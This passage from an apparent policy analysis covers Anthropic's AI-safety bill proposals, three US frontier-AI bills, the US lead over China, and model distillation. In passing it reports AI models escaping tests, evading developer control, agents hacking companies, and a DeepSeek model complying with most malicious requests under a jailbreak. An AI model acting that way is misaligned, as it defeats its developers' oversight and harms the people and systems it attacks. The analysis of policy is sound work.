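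One reply is that experts can settle such details later. In discussing a similar federal bill, FAI, a technology policy think tank, argued that leaving technical decisions to outside specialists would help the law keep up with AI. This is persuasive for choosing tests, since any test written into a statute would soon be out of date, but less so for setting the acceptable level of risk, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

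Anthropic responded to Khan's worry about timing by proposing limits on preemption. Under the framework, Congress could displace state laws only if it passed a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the functions that system covered. Developers that followed the federal rules could still be liable under other state laws.

### The leaked bill of October 2026

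On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing legislators a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but this was only partly true.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

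The figures match those in SB 53. In California they help determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas in the draft they would limit when the government could act. The word "imminent" makes that limit much stricter, because a model that could teach people to make a virus might be extremely dangerous for months before anyone was about to release the virus.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified further problems with the draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the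 court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The framework had warned about this risk and proposed remedies.

The draft would also displace state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argued that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop, though he credited it with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research.

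Hashim thought the draft showed the influence of the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year. This is plausible, because a company that had lost two products to an unexplained order would want a judge involved. But Anthropic's treatment does not explain the draft's lax rules for evaluators, which would not protect the company from officials.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December, Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He had not read it and thought his team had gone beyond its task. These statements suggest that the framework reflects what Amodei wants better than the draft does, but Anthropic's lobbyists gave Congress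 the draft.

### Three federal bills

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would displace stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
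|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Status | Revised House bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
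| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before each release | Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a new version covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new version would still displace state laws and would give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

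That version had three Republican sponsors and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it requires less of developers than the other two.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

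### How the sponsors argue for them

The sponsors justify the proposal mostly by citing public safety and recent failures. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. She listed national security as being at risk, along with public safety and critical infrastructure. Maloy argued that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a model is widely used.

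In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote about developers losing control of AI agents and compared the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan called for a law before the "next major incident". Obernolte argued more broadly that the July version of FRONTIER would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI.

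In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other outside organisations had also asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents. By 2026, legislators gave loss of control as one of their main reasons for acting, although Amodei had told senators in 2023 that it was too abstract for them to address directly.

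### Anthropic's position and its political spending

Anthropic's proposals are the best indication of how it would judge each bill. FRONTIER is closest to the June framework because both depend on independent evaluators. MONITOR would go further by requiring approval for each release, although aviation regulation, which Amodei uses as his model, works in roughly the same way.

By late November, Amodei had moved towards the ideas in the SAFE AI Act. His 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them evaluators embedded in AI companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Neither measure was in the June framework.

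Some safety researchers still thought this was too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thought an international agreement would probably be necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

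In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group campaigns for federal rules and against replacing state laws with weaker federal ones. Anthropic donated months before any of the three federal bills existed, so it was not lobbying for a particular one. A rival network, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

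### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills in their current form.

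## Does arguing from competition with China help or hinder rules on AI risk?

Anthropic has asked Washington for rules that would slow American developers slightly and for controls that would slow Chinese developers much more. It argues that the two belong together because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. That argument could be right about strategy even if it persuaded nobody in Washington. Whether it persuaded anyone, and to do what, is a separate political question.

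### The argument that a lead buys time

Amodei made the argument briefly in his 2023 Senate testimony, saying supply-chain controls would give the country breathing room to regulate its own companies. For the next two years, he mostly gave other reasons for wanting a lead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. His main reason was fear of AI-powered authoritarianism.

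In January 2025, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. They might then use that AI to build better AI and make their lead permanent. Amodei did not mention using the time to make AI safer.

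He returned to that idea a year later. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, admits that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. His way out has four steps:

1. Democracies cannot stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement with them.
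2. Democracies can slow those countries by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. This would work for a few years at most, until they can make their own.
3. Democracies would then have a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still finishing comfortably first.
4. Companies within democracies are also racing one another, so industry standards and regulation would have to govern that race.

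The fourth step makes domestic rules part of the plan. Without them, chip controls create extra time, but no company has to use it to work on safety.

Anthropic's May 2026 post *2028* presents the argument as two scenarios. In one, the US government has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres win customers around the world.

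Anthropic gives a safety reason for preferring the first scenario. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. But the May post's three recommendations are to close loopholes in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. None would require an American developer to test anything, and the post contains very little about how to use a lead once the United States has one. Anthropic had not dropped the fourth step, since it published its proposal for compulsory testing about four weeks later.

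### How large the lead is

In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the American lead over China averaged six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has an interest in the figure, so independent estimates are useful. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), measured the gap when it evaluated a new DeepSeek model. Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* measures a slightly different gap, between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep on their own servers, but many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

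| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Chhabra, July 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 to 9 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Downloadable and closed models | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
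| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark task, much as examiners compare students who have taken different exams. Every 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were 12 to 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

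DeepSeek's model is only about two months behind according to the company's own results. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers could not have tuned their models to. The gap is also wider on private tests in the comparison of downloadable models. The estimates near eight months are therefore probably the best, and Chhabra's range looks fair.

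Percentages make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. But a gap in scores shrinks when both countries' models approach full marks on an easy test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, but they scored 44% and 78% respectively on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

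The lead has been fairly stable, since Amodei's estimate from early 2025 is close to CAISI's from May 2026, but it can change quickly from month to month. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one index. By mid-September, new American models had pushed it to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the AP that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

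The US lead may now be growing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a simultaneous crackdown in November by the US government and American developers on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's newest model falls further behind every month until the next one comes out, so doubling the interval to twelve months would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months, well short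 of the "few years" in Amodei's argument.

### What distillation takes away

Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts each week that helped Chinese laboratories distil its models. He said that without distillation the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead", which by his figures is about twice its current lead.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up with them. Such a developer could invent better methods or copy its rivals' methods, but larger developers can do both too, and they have more compute for experiments. Distillation favours the smaller developer because its rivals have already used the compute to develop the abilities it copies. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

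If each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by about the same amount, a threefold saving in compute would close log 3 ÷ log 10, or about 48%, of a tenfold gap. This is close to Chhabra's estimate, although a fivefold saving would close about 70%. The evidence for any particular figure is thin, but it suggests that Anthropic did not greatly exaggerate.

Distillation does not take much data. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller distilled models perform worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers still need to train their models by trial and error for them to reason well on many kinds of task.

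More recently, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind the leading American models at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

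The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts the model's weak hacking results with its strong general scores and suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so any data Moonshot collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. That could account for the weak results, though Moonshot may instead have had less compute or cared less about hacking. If distillation is the explanation, safeguards on American models also keep some dangerous abilities out of foreign copies. A US law requiring such safeguards would then protect the American lead as well as the public. Anthropic could make this argument to officials who care only about China.

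### How to spend nine months

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and the best Chinese developer will match it in October. The harm from a delay depends on what the American developer delays.

If the developer tests the model for three months before release but continues its research, it keeps almost all of its technical lead. The public gets the model in April, still six months before the Chinese equivalent. A Chinese developer that relies on distillation has to wait until April to start copying, so its own model may be delayed.

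Slowing the research itself uses up much more of the lead, because the Chinese developer keeps advancing. The table compares a nine-month lead with a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's target range, on the assumption that the Chinese developer advances at a steady pace.

| What the American developer does | Nine-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stops research once, for three months | 6 months left | 21 months left |
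| Works at three-quarters speed | Gone in 3 years | Gone in 8 years |
| Works at half speed | Gone in 18 months | Gone in 4 years |

Nine months is therefore enough for serious testing before every release, but not for a long slowdown. Even that generously assumes AI progress stays steady. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a few months could make a far larger difference in ability, and slowing down would do the most harm to a country's competitive position just when loss of control became most likely.

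The example also leaves out other American companies. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and by the start of May OpenAI had a model that was almost as capable. Each company's lead over its nearest American rival is much shorter than the country's lead over China. If one company alone spends nine months on safety, it falls behind its American competitors long before a Chinese company catches up. Only a rule that applies to all American developers can let them use the national lead to take more care, so the fourth step in Amodei's argument matters more than the chip controls before it.

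A lead can be useful even if developers do not slow down, because it gives everyone else time to prepare. Anthropic reported that the makers of Firefox, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. More than three months after Anthropic announced that model, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at hacking. This is probably the best evidence for the strategic argument, since a Chinese developer might have offered such a model to its own government first.

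Kimi K3 also shows why that time is limited. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the United States needs to fix software or stockpile vaccines while it still has the lead, whether or not its own developers slow down.

### The case that race talk feeds the race

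Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Each side might cut corners because it believed the other was doing so, and people would find it harder to discuss openly what they wanted from AI.

Others have criticized Amodei directly. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. One good reason to agree with him is that finishing first is worth very little if nobody can control the system the winner builds, and trying to finish first leaves less time to learn how to control it. The magazine Current Affairs objects to the "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It points out that Amodei's strategy gives more power to an American military whose commander-in-chief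 the magazine considers dangerous.

Amodei partly answers the magazine in his January 2026 essay. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group of actors, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies. He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, despite considerable harm to the company, shows that he meant this.

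Anthropic responds to the concern about provoking a race by saying that China was already competing. Beijing launched its main programmes for domestic chipmaking years before the United States restricted chip exports. This reply is convincing about chips, since China would want its own industry whatever Anthropic wrote, though American restrictions may have made the effort more urgent. Anthropic also cautions that the word "race" can mislead because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, although the 2028 post uses the word several times.

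Anthropic's argument is less convincing on agreements with China. The company supports talks with Chinese AI experts on safety but thinks they have the best prospects when America has a large lead, mainly because a country that is far behind might cooperate in exchange for access to better technology. But the 2028 post also describes a chance to "lock in" the American lead, and *Machines of Loving Grace* expressed the hope that adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies". A Chinese official could easily read safety talks on those terms as an invitation to accept permanent inferiority.

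History does not clearly favour Anthropic's view either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, when neither had a commanding lead. They could check compliance by counting missile silos from space, but no one yet has a reliable way to check what a foreign data centre is training. Amodei is right that this makes a broad agreement to slow down hard to enforce. The objection is weaker for narrow agreements, such as one to keep dangerous biological abilities out of downloadable models, because anyone can download a model and test it.

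Chinese officials have begun to describe American AI in similar terms. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI could threaten China's political and ideological security if hostile forces used it. He named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make software flaws easier to find and exploit, according to ABC News. Other Chinese leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, and also for controls on risk and a global framework for governing AI. It is hard to know whether the government's call for international rules is sincere, and talk of a commanding American lead makes it harder to find out.

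Chinese companies' safety practices give Anthropic a further reason to prefer an American lead. In 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories published any safety test results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are equally good reasons to worry about an open race and to want an agreement with China.

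### What securitisation theory predicts

In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, with colleagues in Copenhagen, developed the theory of securitisation, which explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. In their account, this happens when someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and an audience accepts this, whether or not the threat is real. People then tolerate measures they would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers and shorter debate. Wæver generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and alternatives.

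Applied to Anthropic, the theory predicts that officials who accept the security argument will use exceptional measures and that debate about other aspects of the problem will narrow. Both predictions can be checked.

Exceptional measures did follow, including the Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026 and the secrecy around the voluntary testing framework. Chip controls fit the theory less well, because they are ordinary administrative law and companies have lobbied against them openly and often successfully.

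Debate also narrowed for a time, as Anthropic's March 2025 submission and CAISI's later list of priorities show. This affected the executive branch much more than Congress or the states. But by late 2026, members of Congress were debating models that escape their developers' control, and most of them justified their bills on public safety grounds.

The theory also helps to separate two arguments that Anthropic often makes together. The warning that a terrorist could use Claude to make a virus treats AI as a security problem but leads naturally to rules for American developers, while the warning that China could overtake the United States favors rules for everyone except American developers.

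### An argument that opponents can use too

Anyone can use the China argument to oppose regulation, because any safety rule could slow American companies down. OpenAI used it against state laws in March 2025, and David Sacks and Trump used it against the draft testing order in May 2026. Anthropic had spent years telling the same officials how important America's lead over China was. It believes testing is worth a small delay, but officials could accept its premise about China without sharing that belief.

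The best defence of Anthropic is that officials would not have listened to any other argument. In January 2025, Trump revoked the federal rules on AI safety but kept national security as a goal. A year later, Amodei wrote that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied AI had any risks. Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier judged that the Trump administration would accept nothing beyond voluntary cooperation on testing. On this view, the security argument kept a testing centre open and gave officials experience with frontier models, which a later government could use to make stronger rules.

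This defence holds up fairly well for 2025 but is weaker for 2026, because the administration did respond to concerns other than China. It moved towards testing after Mythos Preview found flaws in software that Americans use every day, a danger that would have existed without China. Some of Trump's supporters wanted compulsory testing, and they worried about powerful technology companies as well as foreign rivals. California had passed a binding law in 2025 without citing competition with China. The defence also applies only to the administration and cannot explain why Anthropic left domestic rules out of its recommendations in the 2028 post, which it published after officials had started to take the danger seriously.

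### What moved the government

If Anthropic's arguments caused a policy, the policy should have come after them and resembled what the company asked for. It also helps to know who else wanted the policy and what reason officials gave for it.

| Outcome | Others who wanted it | Main reason officials gave | Best explanation of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre survives, July 2025 | OpenAI, think tanks | American models preview what adversaries will have | Wide support while the White House was writing its plan |
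| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State legislators, since 2024 | Public safety | The failure of an earlier bill and of the federal moratorium |
| H20 and H200 sales to China allowed, 2025 | Nvidia | Keeping China dependent on American chips (given for the H20) | Nvidia's lobbying |
| Voluntary testing order, June 2026 | OpenAI, some Trump supporters | Powerful models' hacking abilities | Mythos Preview, two months earlier |
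| Export controls on Claude models, June 2026 | National Security Agency | Weak safeguards | Amazon's warning the day before |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Members of Congress | Chinese use of chips abroad | The smuggling scandal |

Chip policy is the clearest test of whether Anthropic's argument influenced the government. Anthropic's position hardly changed between early 2025 and late 2026, so it cannot explain why the government restricted the H20, allowed it again, allowed a much stronger chip and then restricted rentals abroad. Nvidia's lobbying better explains the looser rules, and the scandal over its Singapore customer better explains the tighter ones. The controls also date from 2022, before Amodei first asked senators to secure the chip supply chain. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that American policymakers had "largely" rejected both chip controls and judicious regulation,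 even though Anthropic had pushed hard for them.

The administration's priorities explain much of the rest. Trump made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy within days of taking office, before Anthropic sent its recommendations. The administration also influenced Anthropic. In January 2026, Amodei mocked the idea that America wins by "spreading our tech stack around the world", which people had used to justify selling chips to China. In May, Anthropic recommended promoting exports of American AI and praised the administration's efforts to do so. The positions are compatible because Anthropic still opposed sales to China, but the company had adopted one of the government's aims and much of its language.

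Incidents fit the timing of the 2026 measures better than any argument does. Anthropic had warned about cyberattacks for years, but the administration began to negotiate a testing order only after a model had found the flaws. Anthropic's role is hard to separate from that incident, because the company built the model, tested it and told the government. But officials would probably have responded to the same evidence even if Anthropic had never mentioned China, and OpenAI would have brought them similar evidence within weeks. When AI agents broke into companies' systems that summer, the effect in Congress was comparable, and the evidence came from the developers' own failures.

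Public opinion is the remaining rival explanation. In June 2026, Amodei attributed policymakers' new openness to clear evidence of AI's risks, its growing economic effects, and a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches". He did not list competition with China. In polls, large majorities of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, which supports his account. But public opinion alone has not produced a binding federal law, and it probably explains why so many legislators began writing bills in 2026 better than it explains the White House's actions.

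Anthropic's argument about China most plausibly made a difference to policy on distillation. Only developers can see which accounts are copying their models, so the government depends on them for evidence. The White House science office issued a memo on the practice, a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it, and Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot concerned one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google also complained about distillation, so these measures can't be credited to Anthropic alone. The measures all target Chinese developers, and none requires an American company to make its models safer.
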